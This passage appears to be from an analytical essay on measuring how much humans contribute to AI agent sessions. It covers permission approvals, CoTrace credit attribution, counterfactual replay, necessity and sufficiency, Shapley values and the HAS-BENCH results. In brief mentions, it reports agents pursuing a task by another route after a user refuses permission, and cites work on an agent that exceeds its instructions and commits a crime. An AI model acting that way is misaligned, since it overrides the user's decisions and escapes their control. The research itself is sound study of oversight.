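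*Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, similarly suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving rather than from growing trust. The prompts are part of the problem because, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, they show the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A novice could therefore read every prompt carefully and still have no basis for refusing.

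Refusals are more informative than approvals because they are rarer. At a 97% approval rate, a single "no" carries about 5 bits of information. But it may have little effect on the outcome, because agents often try another way to do the task when a user denies permission. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. We therefore have to look at what the agent did next to judge what a refusal contributed.

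### Why interventions and failure go together

People mostly intervene because something has gone wrong. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. The web users Guo and colleagues studied stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing or got stuck in a loop. An intervention is therefore a sign of trouble as well as a possible fix.

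The most detailed evidence comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for breakdowns between developer and agent, and found 16,118. Only 9% of these breakdowns reached a visible resolution in the log, and 91% of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the user. The 91% figure doesn't show how often agents need a user's help to recover, because the researchers identified breakdowns by looking for pushback from the developer. If an agent noticed and fixed its own mistake before the developer objected, the episode was not counted.

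Because trouble attracts interventions, pooling easy and hard tasks can reverse the apparent relationship between intervening and succeeding. Imagine 200 sessions, half of them on easy tasks and half on hard ones:

| Tasks | Succeeded without intervention | Succeeded with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 76 of 100 (76%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

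Sessions with an intervention succeeded more often than those without on easy tasks, and twice as often on hard ones. But an analyst who saw only the totals in the bottom row would conclude that interventions are harmful or, at best, useless. The totals mislead because 80 of the 100 sessions with an intervention were on hard tasks, compared with 20 of the 100 without. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If we weight easy and hard tasks equally in each group, the success rate is 55% without intervention and 67.5% with it.

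The adjusted gap of 12.5 points still does not measure the effect of intervening. Tasks within the "hard" group also vary in difficulty, and if people intervene in the hardest of them, the gap is too small. It could also be too large, because people may silently abandon hopeless sessions and type corrections only in sessions that were already likely to succeed. Counting interventions more precisely would not remove either error. Removing them requires comparing runs of the same session with and without the person's later inputs.

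Adjusting for difficulty also requires measuring difficulty independently of the session. If a coder reads the whole log and rates a task as hard because the user corrected the agent four times, the rating depends partly on the interventions. The coder should rate the task from the opening request alone, or from how often other people and agents have solved it.

### What counts can support

Counts describe involvement well if they separate the different kinds of input and are reported with the permission settings. A fair description of the invented session would give separate totals for approvals, tool calls that ran without an approval request, and unprompted messages, and would add that none of the messages required knowledge of security. This is far more informative than "0.73 interventions per tool call", and it leaves open whether the messages mattered.

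Counts can also give a rough estimate of how much of a person's attention a session took, which affects how many agents one person can run at once. Suppose that an approval takes five seconds and a typed message takes 30. The novice in the invented example then spent two minutes on approvals and three on messages for half an hour of work by the agent. If auto mode had handled the approvals, the total would have fallen to three minutes, even though the novice sent the same messages.

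Such an estimate is a minimum because it leaves out the time people spend reading and keeping track of what the agent is doing. Of the developers whom Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed, 83% said agents had reduced their workload. But 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 58% said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. A novice who tries to follow the work may need longer than these developers, while one who doesn't try may spend no more than the five minutes.

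## Who supplied the goals and requirements?

The invented log contains one goal reformulation, the novice's request for a written explanation, but we can't tell from the count where the idea came from. The novice may have planned the request from the start, remembered it from a list of next steps the agent offered several messages earlier, or asked for something clearer after failing to follow one of the agent's progress notes. The log would contain the same words in every case. But if the idea came from the agent, it might have written an explanation even for a person who typed only "continue".

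A goal can also come from outside the session. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a senior designer who was a novice in the task's domain and sent only two prompts. In one, the designer pasted in the full task brief and asked for a plan. In the other, the designer asked whether the prototype met all the requirements. A coder who attributed requirements only by who typed them would credit the designer with every requirement in the brief.

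An analyst can recover some of this history by reading the agent's previous turn. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, counts a message as a redirection only if the person changed the approach or the work because of what the agent had done. Giving the next step after the agent has finished doesn't count. This rule separates reactions from new requests, but a new request may still have come from a menu or a brief.

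### How CoTrace divides the credit

Kim and colleagues built CoTrace, a program that uses language models to trace each requirement in a conversation back to the messages it came from. It represents a goal as a pair, g = (o, R), where o is the desired outcome, such as a one-day itinerary for New York, and R is a set of requirements, such as "include a rest stop after lunch". A requirement is the smallest condition that someone could check with a yes or no. It must also be explicit and binding, so "ideally, keep it short" is not a requirement.

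The program works in four stages:

1. A language model splits each message into *actions*, such as asking for something or supplying code, and identifies the outcomes. It labels the speaker's role in each action as *shaper* (proposing goals, ideas or requirements), *executor* (doing the work) or "other".
2. A model extracts the requirements for each outcome and records which actions created, revised or deleted them.
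3. The program finds earlier turns that resemble, in meaning, the turn where the requirement first appeared. A model then judges whether the actions in those turns influenced the requirement, and which later actions fulfilled it.
4. The program converts these judgements into scores and adds them up.

An action has *direct influence* on a requirement if it explicitly creates, changes or otherwise operates on it. It has *indirect influence* if it only supplies context that leads someone to the requirement, as when an agent shows a draft and the person notices that something is missing. The influence score I(a → r) of action a on requirement r is 5 if the action belongs to the turn that created the requirement, 4 or 5 for other direct influence, 1 to 3 for indirect influence, and 0 if there is no connection. The contribution of speaker p in role ρ to requirement r is then

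M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r),

where the sum runs over all the actions that p performed in that role.

We can apply this to three requirements from the invented session. The novice's opening request established that the site must accept the answer (5 for shaping), and the agent found the right string (5 for execution). Later the novice asked for a written explanation (5 for shaping), and the agent wrote it (5 for execution). If a progress note from the agent prompted that request, the note had indirect influence, say 2, which counts as execution because the agent was reporting its work. Finally, suppose the agent declared that the explanation must list every command (5 for shaping) and then wrote the list (5 for execution). The novice's request led indirectly to this requirement, so the novice gets another 3.

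| Requirement | Novice, shaping | Agent, shaping | Novice, execution | Agent, execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site accepts the answer | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| There is a written explanation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| The explanation lists every command | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 5 | 0 | 17 |

The novice therefore has 13/18, or 72%, of the shaping and none of the execution. (To keep the sums short, the table treats the agent's work on each requirement as one action and assumes that the model found no link between the steering messages and any requirement.)

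The table leaves out the error correction, which may have been the novice's most useful message. It supplied information without proposing a requirement or doing the work, so the model would probably label it "other", which doesn't count toward the role scores. Repetition also raises the sum. If the novice had asked for the explanation twice more, at 4 points each, their share of the shaping would have risen to 21/26, or 81%, although the agent would have learned nothing new.

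### What people and models contributed in real conversations

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations with commercial chatbots, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, users accounted for 75–89% of the shaping and models for 96–99% of the execution. Models rarely set the overall outcome but contributed more as goals became more specific. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than users did. In technical tasks, models added some kinds of requirements that users rarely specified, such as technical constraints and checks for correctness.

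The researchers kept only conversations with at least eight messages, so the sample excludes sessions where someone makes one request and leaves. Those sessions are the clearest cases of a person who only triggers the agent's work.

Much of what people asked for was a response to what the model had produced. One of the researchers examined 30 requirements that users had created under the model's indirect influence. Eighteen followed something the model had supplied, such as a draft, some background or a plan. The researcher classified none as a choice from a list of options, but could not classify five. CoTrace's shaping share probably understates this kind of influence, because a model that produces a draft is acting as an executor. Any influence the draft has on the user's next request is counted as execution, as with the progress note in the invented session.

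The results look very different when the model is an agent. Kim and colleagues used, for comparison, logs from *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), a platform where people and agents work in a shared environment.

| Task | Share of requirements from the model, chatbot | Share of requirements from the model, agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
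| Planning | 38% | 18% |

CoTrace counts only requirements that someone states, so it misses those an agent settles by acting without saying anything. In a simulation where language models played both the user and the agent, the researchers made the agent send a message before every tool call, and the share of requirements to which it directly contributed rose from 24.5% to 42.9%. Some of the gap in the table may therefore reflect how much agents write down, rather than how many decisions they leave to people. The chatbot and agent logs also come from different people using different models, and the agents ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old.

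A vague user also leaves more for the model to specify. When the simulated users treated their preferences as tentative and revealed them gradually, the model's share of new requirements rose from 31% to 70%. A novice who doesn't know which details matter might have a similar effect, but the experiment included no novices and no human users.

### How people judged their own contributions

People are not very good at remembering who decided what. Kim and colleagues asked ten students to plan a day trip with a chatbot, rate their own and the chatbot's contributions from 1 to 5, and rate them again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. The students' ratings of their own contribution to execution fell by 1.8 points on average. Ratings of their own goal-shaping rose by only 0.2 on average, but individual ratings moved in both directions, typically by one point. Nine of the ten said the tool had helped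 them notice things they had missed. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

The revised ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have anchored on the numbers they were shown. One participant objected that the tool gave no credit for the mental work of choosing between the chatbot's suggestions. The instructions also told participants that the trip was for their parents, who wanted a relaxed pace, famous landmarks and places to sit down. A participant who passed on these wishes would get credit for shaping requirements that the researchers had written.

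### How far to trust the scores

One of the researchers checked samples of CoTrace's output from 37 conversations and judged 96.6% of the goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels to be correct. This check didn't measure how many requirements the program missed. Of the nine incorrect influence labels, six credited the wrong party, which is a serious error when the purpose is to divide credit.

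The results also depend on which language model does the judging. GPT-5.2, which did most of it, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet overlapped by 70% on average in the actions they linked to matching requirements. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, overlapped with GPT-5.2 by only 28%. It traced 77% of requirements to the assistant, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2, so relying on it could reverse the conclusion about who shaped the goals. The researchers also added random errors to the labels, and their main findings usually survived even when 30% of the labels were wrong. This test doesn't show what would happen if a model consistently favoured one party, because those errors would shift every average in the same direction instead of partly cancelling out over the 638 conversations.

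None of this work tested novices on harmful tasks. The participants in the user study used AI at least once a week and were planning a trip, a familiar task. CoTrace also accepts stated goals without trying to infer hidden intentions, so its account of a session would be wrong if the user had lied about what they wanted.

### Shaping a goal is not the same as achieving it

Even if we accept the scores, the invented novice's 72% share of the shaping doesn't show a large contribution to the agent's success. Five of the novice's 13 points come from the opening request, which the stand-in's session would also contain, and the other eight concern the explanation. If success means solving the exercise, the novice could have supplied most of the goals and still have made no difference to the chance of success, d, because a person can want an exercise solved without knowing how to solve it.

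Some evidence suggests that specifying more does not in itself produce better work. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, the number of requirements created in a session had almost no correlation with output quality (−0.002). *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) calculated a weighted length for each interaction by adding the length of the user's messages to half the length of the agent's. Among travel-planning sessions in the top quality bracket, the greatest weighted length was 70 times the smallest. The relationship varies by task, however. When people and agents wrote summaries of related research, longer interactions tended to accompany better results (correlation 0.55).

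One could argue that deciding what to attempt is itself a contribution, and sometimes the decisive one. Suppose the agent is stuck on exercise B, which it has a 10% chance of solving if it carries on, and it would have an 80% chance of solving exercise A. The novice tells it to try A instead, when the stand-in would have said "continue". If solving either exercise counts as success, and the agent never returns to B, the novice has raised the chance of success from 10% to 80%. This is a large value of d, and the novice needed only the sense to give up on something that wasn't working. But if only B counts, the same message has reduced the chance from 10% to zero.

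The reply is right about people who would be satisfied with any of several outcomes. It also shows why researchers should fix the standard of success before they read the log and then report results against both the original and the final goal. Otherwise a novice can turn any failure into a success by dropping the requirement that the agent failed to meet. (Choosing a feasible goal in the opening request may matter just as much, but the stand-in inherits that choice.)

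Studies of people working with AI give the reply some support. Shao and colleagues had people with relevant expertise or practical needs work with an agent and compare the results with those of an agent working alone. The participants preferred the joint result for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of research summaries. In data analysis, the agent did most of the coding and interpretation, and people mainly contributed new questions. But the lone agent had only the initial query, so participants may have preferred the joint results partly because they could give the other agent more information about what they wanted.

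Refining goals may also depend more on skill with AI than on knowledge of the field. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) sampled 27,000 conversations and found that fluent users refined their goals and examined the output critically as they went. Someone who knows nothing about security could do some of this.

Noticing a failure and reporting it, as the invented novice did, often isn't enough for the agent to fix it. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents implemented a newly requested behaviour at the first attempt in 77.3% of cases. But when a stage failed its checks and the agents received corrective feedback, they made only 15.4% of these stages fully correct within two revisions.

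The way a person supplies requirements can also lower an agent's success rate. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) lists requirements that the user never stated among the causes of agents' failures. But when the researchers replaced a neutral simulated user with an "expert nitpicker", the number of exchanges nearly doubled and the success rate fell by 4 points for one model and almost 7 for another.

### Why a trace cannot settle responsibility

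As Ye argued, records of who contributed what can't settle who is to blame, and that includes CoTrace's records. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and assess the same pair of students from their logs. One assessor gave a student zero because the AI had done the assignment, while the other gave the same student full marks. After seeing CoTrace's analysis, the assessors revised some of their estimates of how much the students had relied on AI, but neither changed a grade.

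Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Nobody Did This*, doubt that the record can establish whose idea something was. People often develop ideas in dialogue with an agent and may never have known which parts were theirs. They can also prompt, review and accept work without being able to defend it. The researchers designed a workshop exercise in which groups receive a report, its drafts and a full log of the agents' involvement, and have to work out who thought of the central framing. They expected that groups would not be able to answer definitively from the log. This objection is strongest for ideas that took shape gradually. If a novice names a target in the opening request, there is little doubt that the novice introduced it into the session, though someone else may have suggested it beforehand.

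The law can also treat the same contribution differently when assigning credit than when assigning blame. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), merely providing prompts does not give a person copyright in what the AI produces. But under the U.S. Code's *Principals* (2011), a section of federal criminal law, anyone who wilfully causes another to do something that would be a crime is punishable as if they had done it themselves. The section's notes say this applies even if the person acted through an "innocent agent or instrumentality", so someone who only triggered the act could be fully guilty.

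Who supplied the goal matters more when the user asked for something lawful. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers an agent that goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime while pursuing a legal objective. The user may not have intended or foreseen the crime, and the agent has no legal personality, so it may be unclear whether anyone is responsible. A log showing that the agent introduced the criminal step would be important evidence about the user's intent. If the user then read and approved the proposal, that approval could matter a great deal to a court, even if a script would have given the agent the same answer.

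## Would the agent have succeeded without the novice's later inputs?

The invented log does not show whether the novice's message about the rejected answer led the agent to the right one, and reading it more closely will not help. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label assigned to a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the outcome from something that merely occurred alongside it. Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay* that, on a 2025 benchmark, the best language model working from transcripts identified the step that caused an agent's failure only about 14% of the time. To find out whether the message mattered, researchers have to run the session again without it.

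### Restarting from a saved point

To test a single message, researchers need a saved copy of the session from just before the novice sent it. They then:

1. restore the files, the running programs and the conversation to that point;
2. send the novice's message in one branch, and in the other do what the stand-in would have done (type "continue" if the agent has stopped, or send nothing if it is still working);
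3. let the stand-in handle everything after that in both branches, until the agent finishes;
4. repeat both branches many times and compare the success rates.

Everything after the message must be rerun, because the agent's later steps were partly a response to it. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for explaining agents' failures, does this by replacing a chosen step, keeping the steps before it and re-executing all the later ones. Deleting the message but leaving the files in their final state would not work, because if the message had led the agent to change a file, the agent would find the change with nothing in its history that could have produced it.

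The closest published parallel to the stand-in comparison is a benchmark that tests whether AI models can repair other agents' failed runs. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restored a simulated retailer's back office to its state before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with one proposed by another model, and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, they repeated the procedure with the agent's original action, also five times, and subtracted that success rate. On 62 failures that the agents rarely recovered from alone, the best model's single replacement action raised the success rate by 51 points more than the placebo did, so one input can decide an outcome. Timing also mattered, because one strong model's score fell by 17 points when it was required to intervene at the last step.

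The placebo is important because the recorded session is an unfair baseline. For example, a novice's messages might make no difference in a task where the agent succeeds 60% of the time with or without them. If an analyst picks a successful session and replays it with the stand-in, 40% of the replays would fail. Replays with the novice's own messages would fail just as often, so it would be a mistake to credit the novice with those 40 points. The drop appears because the analyst chose a session that had succeeded.

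Testing all the novice's later inputs at once is harder. The researchers have to restart from the opening request, and the agent may then take a different route on which the recorded messages no longer make sense. For example, "The site rejected that answer" doesn't help an agent that hasn't proposed an answer yet. Bringing back the same novice doesn't help much either, because they have already seen the exercise solved. The practical solution is to recruit many novices, start every session with the same opening request, and randomly assign each session to a novice or the stand-in. This measures novices' average contribution, but is less informative about the person in the original log.

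### Why one replay proves little

An agent can act differently each time it is run on the same inputs. Shah points out that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from word choice, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way the provider groups requests. The same intervention can therefore lead to different outcomes, some more likely than others, and a single replay shows only one of them.

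Canale and Soulis's data show that a single success can be unreliable. They replayed each of 65 recorded successes five times from an early point in the run, without changing what the agent did at that point. They kept only the 41 that succeeded again in at least four of the five replays.

Suppose that the true success rate is 80% with the novice and 60% with the stand-in. If we run each once, the results will be the same 56% of the time. The novice will do better 32% of the time, and the stand-in will do better 12% of the time, which would wrongly suggest that the novice was a hindrance. *RippleCP* (2026), which uses paired runs to measure the value of saving a coding agent's work, ran into the same problem. It repeated the unstable comparisons and never discarded a result for having the wrong sign. With ten runs in each condition, the margin of error on our 20-point difference is about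 39 points. It takes around 80 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

More runs don't help if the restored session differs from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent test environment at 24 points, restored it, and continued with a fixed script in place of a language model. The environment made tools fail at random, 5% of the time in one test and 20% in another. The restored copies differed from the live run at 9 of the 24 points in the first test and 20 in the second. They always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the fault. The saved files were identical, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp had not saved the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they restored that as well, the differences disappeared.

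None of these differences changed the final grade. To compare success rates, the restored session only has to succeed as often as the original would have, and both branches have to start from the same restored state. But *RippleCP* saves the files and the transcript, not the running programs, and this would bias the comparison if the novice's contribution was to restart a frozen program. The replay would begin with the frozen program already gone, leaving the novice nothing to fix.

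No saved copy captures everything. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, lists hidden state, irreversible actions and changing external services among the limits on replay. The training site in the invented session is an external service, and it may keep a record of the answer it rejected or issue a new hidden string for each attempt. Researchers can avoid this by running the exercise on their own copy of the site. They can seldom do this with a log from a real attack, because the systems involved belonged to someone else and have changed since.

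### What the stand-in separates

Suppose that researchers run the invented exercise many times under four conditions, counting a session as a success if the site accepts the answer:

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Novice without the agent | 0.05 |
| Agent with the opening request only | 0.50 |
| Agent with the opening request and the stand-in | 0.60 |
| Agent with the novice throughout | 0.80 |

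In the second condition, the researchers grant all permissions in advance, so the agent never waits for a "yes", and nobody replies if it stops for any other reason. The success rate is 0.50 in this condition and 0.80 with the novice's later inputs, a gain of 0.30. The stand-in, which sends "continue" whenever the agent stops, raises the rate from 0.50 to 0.60, so persistence accounts for 0.10 of the gain. The remaining 0.20 comes from what the novice said and when. This is the difference d, and because it is greater than zero, the novice is an essential component.

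Silence is a poor comparator because the result depends heavily on the software's permission settings. If the agent had to wait for approvals, a silent session would never succeed, and the novice would get credit for the whole 0.80. If permissions were granted in advance, that credit would fall to 0.30, although the novice does nothing differently. The stand-in approves every request, so d is the same under either setting.

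A novice who only keeps the agent working still contributes. An agent that says it has finished, or offers possible next steps and waits, may need only a message telling it to continue. But sending that message takes no knowledge or attention, and a few lines of code can do it. A study that compared novices' inputs with no input could therefore report a large human contribution that consisted mostly of such messages.

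A message can help the agent without containing special knowledge, and all five of the invented novice's messages were common sense. To find out which part of the content mattered, researchers can add scripts that do slightly more than the stand-in. One might submit each answer to the site and report the verdict to the agent. If the agent succeeded 75% of the time with this script, then three-quarters of the 0.20 would come from passing on information that the site gives anyone. Another control is a placebo message, one of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's ways of altering an agent's history. It has the same length and position as the real message but contains nothing useful. If a placebo works as well as "Leave this page and try another", then the real message helped by interrupting the agent rather than through its advice.

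These scripts have to take the user's turns in the conversation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which models saw the same wrong claim either as their own earlier reasoning or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models were 23 to 93 points more likely to correct the claim explicitly when it seemed to come from one of those other sources.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The difference of 0.20 is an average over sessions. People usually want to know about one of them: this session succeeded, so would it have failed without the novice? Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define two quantities for questions of this kind. In our case:

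- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that a session which succeeded with the novice would have failed with the stand-in.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that a session which failed with the stand-in would have succeeded with the novice.

Under two assumptions, both follow from the success rates:

necessity = (p<sub>N</sub> − p<sub>S</sub>) / p<sub>N</sub> = (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.25

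sufficiency = (p<sub>N</sub> − p<sub>S</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>S</sub>) = (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50

So a quarter of the novice's successes needed the novice, and the novice would have rescued half of the stand-in's failures. The two numbers can be far apart because they have different denominators. If the stand-in succeeded 90% of the time and the novice 99%, necessity would be only 0.09 but sufficiency would be 0.90, because the stand-in would rarely fail and the novice would rescue most of the failures that did occur.

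The first assumption is that nothing else affects both who directs the agent and whether it succeeds. Random assignment guarantees this, but everyday logs do not.

The second is that the novice's input never hurts, so no session that would have succeeded with the stand-in fails with the novice. Tian and Pearl call this monotonicity. To see what it does, imagine 100 sessions and suppose we could know how each would have turned out both ways:

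| What would have happened | Novice never hurts | Novice hurts as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Success with either | 60 | 40 |
| Success only with the novice | 20 | 40 |
| Success only with the stand-in | 0 | 20 |
| Failure with either | 20 | 0 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Probability of sufficiency | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In both columns the novice succeeds in 80 sessions and the stand-in in 60, so an experiment would produce identical results. If we drop the assumption, we can only say that necessity lies between 0.25 and 0.50, and sufficiency between 0.50 and 1. A novice who does harm scores higher on both because a novice who ruins 20 sessions has to rescue 40 others to reach the same total.

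The assumption is doubtful for people directing agents. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) let an agent playing the computer game Minecraft ask a human expert for help after repeated failures. Success rates rose by 32% on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70% on the hardest. But they warn that raw advice, even from an expert, can lead an agent into new errors, and they trained a separate model to question the expert and turn the answers into a usable plan. A novice's advice is presumably no safer. Some of the expert's help also depended on familiarity with the game, such as knowing that the best way to find stone is to dig down.

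Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a factor to more than double the risk of a harm before holding someone responsible, because the probability that the factor was necessary for the harm must then exceed one half. The invented novice raises the chance of success by only a third, and the probability that the novice's later inputs were necessary is at most 0.50, so the evidence could not show that a given success more likely than not depended on them.

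### Dividing the credit between two players

Lewontin objected that no one can divide a single result between causes that interact. Game theorists nevertheless have a rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work, the *Shapley value*. Each player's share is the amount the result improves when that player joins, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time.

With two players there are only two orders. If the novice comes first, they add what they can achieve alone. If the agent comes first, the novice adds the difference between the joint result and the agent's own. Write v for the success rate of whoever is present. The novice's share is then

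½ × v(novice) + ½ × [v(novice and agent) − v(agent)].

The novice alone succeeds 5% of the time and the pair 80%. There are two reasonable ways to define the agent's success rate alone. If we treat the opening request as part of the agent's task, the rate is 60%, which is what the agent achieves with the stand-in. If we treat the request as the novice's contribution, the rate is 0%, because the agent does nothing without a request.

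| | Request credited to the agent | Request credited to the novice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.60 | 0 |
| Novice's share of the 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.425 |
| Agent's share of the 0.80 | 0.675 | 0.375 |

The same experiments therefore give the novice 16% of the credit if we count only what the novice added once the task was under way, or 53% if we also count starting it. Further measurement can't settle which figure to use, because the two figures measure different things. Anyone who reports a Shapley share for a human and an agent should say who gets credit for the opening request, since that choice can affect the share more than anything in the rest of the log.

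When the novice is credited with the request, the value also fails to separate essential components from triggers. If a novice's later inputs add nothing, the pair succeeds 60% of the time, the same as the stand-in. The novice's share is then ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.325, or 54% of the total, which is a slightly higher percentage than for the novice whose messages did help.

The rule is attractive because it is the only one with all four properties listed in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024). The shares add up to the total, a player who changes nothing gets nothing, players who contribute equally get equal shares, and a player's share depends only on what they add and never falls when they add more. These properties determine how to divide a result fairly once we know what each group of players can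 achieve, but not which player the opening request belongs to.

The Shapley value is more useful for inputs that work together. Shah built an artificial example in which a run went wrong only if two separate steps both went wrong. Testing each step alone, with the other fixed at its wrong value, made each look fully responsible, so the two effects added up to more than the total. The Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, out of a total of about 0.91. Testing the invented novice's messages one at a time can cause the opposite error. If either the error correction or a steering message would have been enough to rescue the session, removing only one of them changes nothing, so both look useless.

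Calculating shares for all five messages would require testing up to 32 combinations of them, or up to 2,560 runs of one exercise at 80 runs per combination. Shah reduces the number of runs by sampling combinations at random, which makes the shares less precise.

### How an effect reaches the outcome

A single human decision early in a session can change what each participant does afterwards. Triantafyllou and colleagues separate these effects using the example of a clinician and an AI system treating a simulated patient for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In each round, the AI recommends a treatment, and the clinician accepts it or substitutes another. In one run, the treatment failed after the clinician accepted a recommendation at step 10 that included mechanical ventilation. The researchers estimate that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician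 had overridden that recommendation and given drugs that raise blood pressure.

They call this the *total counterfactual effect* of the alternative action. It is the expected outcome if that one action had been different, given everything else we know about the run, minus the actual outcome. If we score success as 1 and failure as 0, the effect here is 0.82 − 0 = 0.82.

The alternative treatment could change the patient's condition and lead the AI and the clinician to make different decisions later. To isolate the effect of those later decisions, the researchers calculate what would have happened if the AI and the clinician had acted as they would after the alternative treatment, but the patient's condition had responded as though the original treatment had been given. The later decisions account for 0.374, or 45.6%, of the effect, and the change in the patient accounts for the other 0.446,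 or 54.4%. The researchers then use the Shapley value to divide the 0.374 between the AI and the clinician, and more of it goes to the AI.

The split matters for judging people because a clinician can reasonably be expected to know what a drug does to a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system will react. The researchers suggest that if we excuse the clinician for the AI's reactions, the clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all of it.

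The same distinction applies to the novice. A steering message affects the outcome only through what the agent does next. When the novice edits a file or restarts a frozen program, they change the environment directly, and the effect may be much the same whichever agent is working. This suggests that the value of a steering message will vary more between models than the value of a repair. A message that corrects a mistake could have no value with a newer model that doesn't make that mistake.

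Estimates like these require more than a log. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that several models of how a system works can fit the same observations perfectly and still give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise. In the two columns of 100 sessions, for example, the total counterfactual effect of substituting the stand-in in a session that succeeded with the novice is −0.25 if the first column is right and −0.50 if the second is, and we can't determine which from any record of outcomes.

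The researchers get a single answer by making assumptions. One is that the unobserved chance events in a run are independent of one another. Another is, roughly, that good luck under one action is never bad luck under another. In the invented example, an assumption of this kind would select the first column. The researchers acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

Replays don't remove this difficulty, because the luck is different each time. If we rerun a successful session from the opening request with the stand-in, it will fail 40% of the time, since the stand-in succeeds 60% of the time. The probability of necessity is instead the chance that the same session, with the same luck, would have failed with the stand-in, and it could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.50. For most purposes the replay figure is enough. Someone estimating how often agents would succeed without skilled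 users needs only the success rates.

### Full automation and equal partnership

HAS-BENCH is the largest published comparison of agents with and without a human partner. Wu and colleagues ran five models on 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. The agent worked alone under *full automation*, while under *equal partnership* it could consult a human partner, who could answer questions, comment on drafts and authorise actions.

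On average, partnership raised the share of tasks completed by 8.4 points. Wu and colleagues also report a *rescue rate*, the share of tasks failed under full automation that succeeded under partnership. The highest was 65.4%, for GPT-4.1 on research tasks. That figure represents 17 of 26 failures. Across all six domains, GPT-4.1's average was 28.1%, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was rescued from only 0.5% of its failures. A model has to be capable enough to use the help. (All five models are now old, and current agents would fail fewer of these tasks in the first place.)

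The rescue rate doesn't count tasks that the agent completes alone but fails with a partner. Working alone, GPT-4.1 completed five of the 31 airline tasks. With a partner, it completed three, two of which it had failed alone, so it failed four of the five tasks it had originally completed.

Giving the human more initiative brought smaller gains. In a third arrangement, tested with GPT-4.1 on coding and research, the human also volunteered relevant information at a fixed point:

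| Tasks | Full automation | Equal partnership | Human volunteers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

After the last step, 27 tasks that had failed under equal partnership succeeded, but 13 that had succeeded failed. In research, eight tasks improved this way and seven got worse. A language model classified seven of the 13 new failures as caused by information that came too early and six as caused by redundant or distracting information. If that is right, the assumption that human input never hurts is false even for a partner who has the correct information.

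But each model attempted each task only once in each arrangement, so we can't tell how many of these rescues and breakages were luck. Some failures would have become successes on a second try with no human present, and HAS-BENCH had no such reruns for comparison. Canale and Soulis cite a dataset in which unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of failures. A similar rate in HAS-BENCH would account for very little of the 65.4%, but a larger share of the 28.1%.

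Full automation also differs from the stand-in because nobody told the agent to continue if it stopped too soon. HAS-BENCH's comparison therefore corresponds to 0.50 versus 0.80 in the invented example, and its gains combine the effect of being told to continue with the effect of the content of the inputs.

The choice of tasks favours the human as well. Wu and colleagues adapted existing tasks to give the human a part, often by giving them information that the agent lacked. Language models then screened out any tasks that an agent could complete identically by itself. In one airline task, the agent working alone rebooked the passenger in business class because nobody had told it that they wanted economy. When it had a partner, it asked which class to book. The human contributed no skill at rebooking flights, only a requirement that a fuller opening request would have included. The benchmark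 is a good test of whether agents can use a human who knows something they don't, but it doesn't measure how often agents need one.

### The humans were simulated

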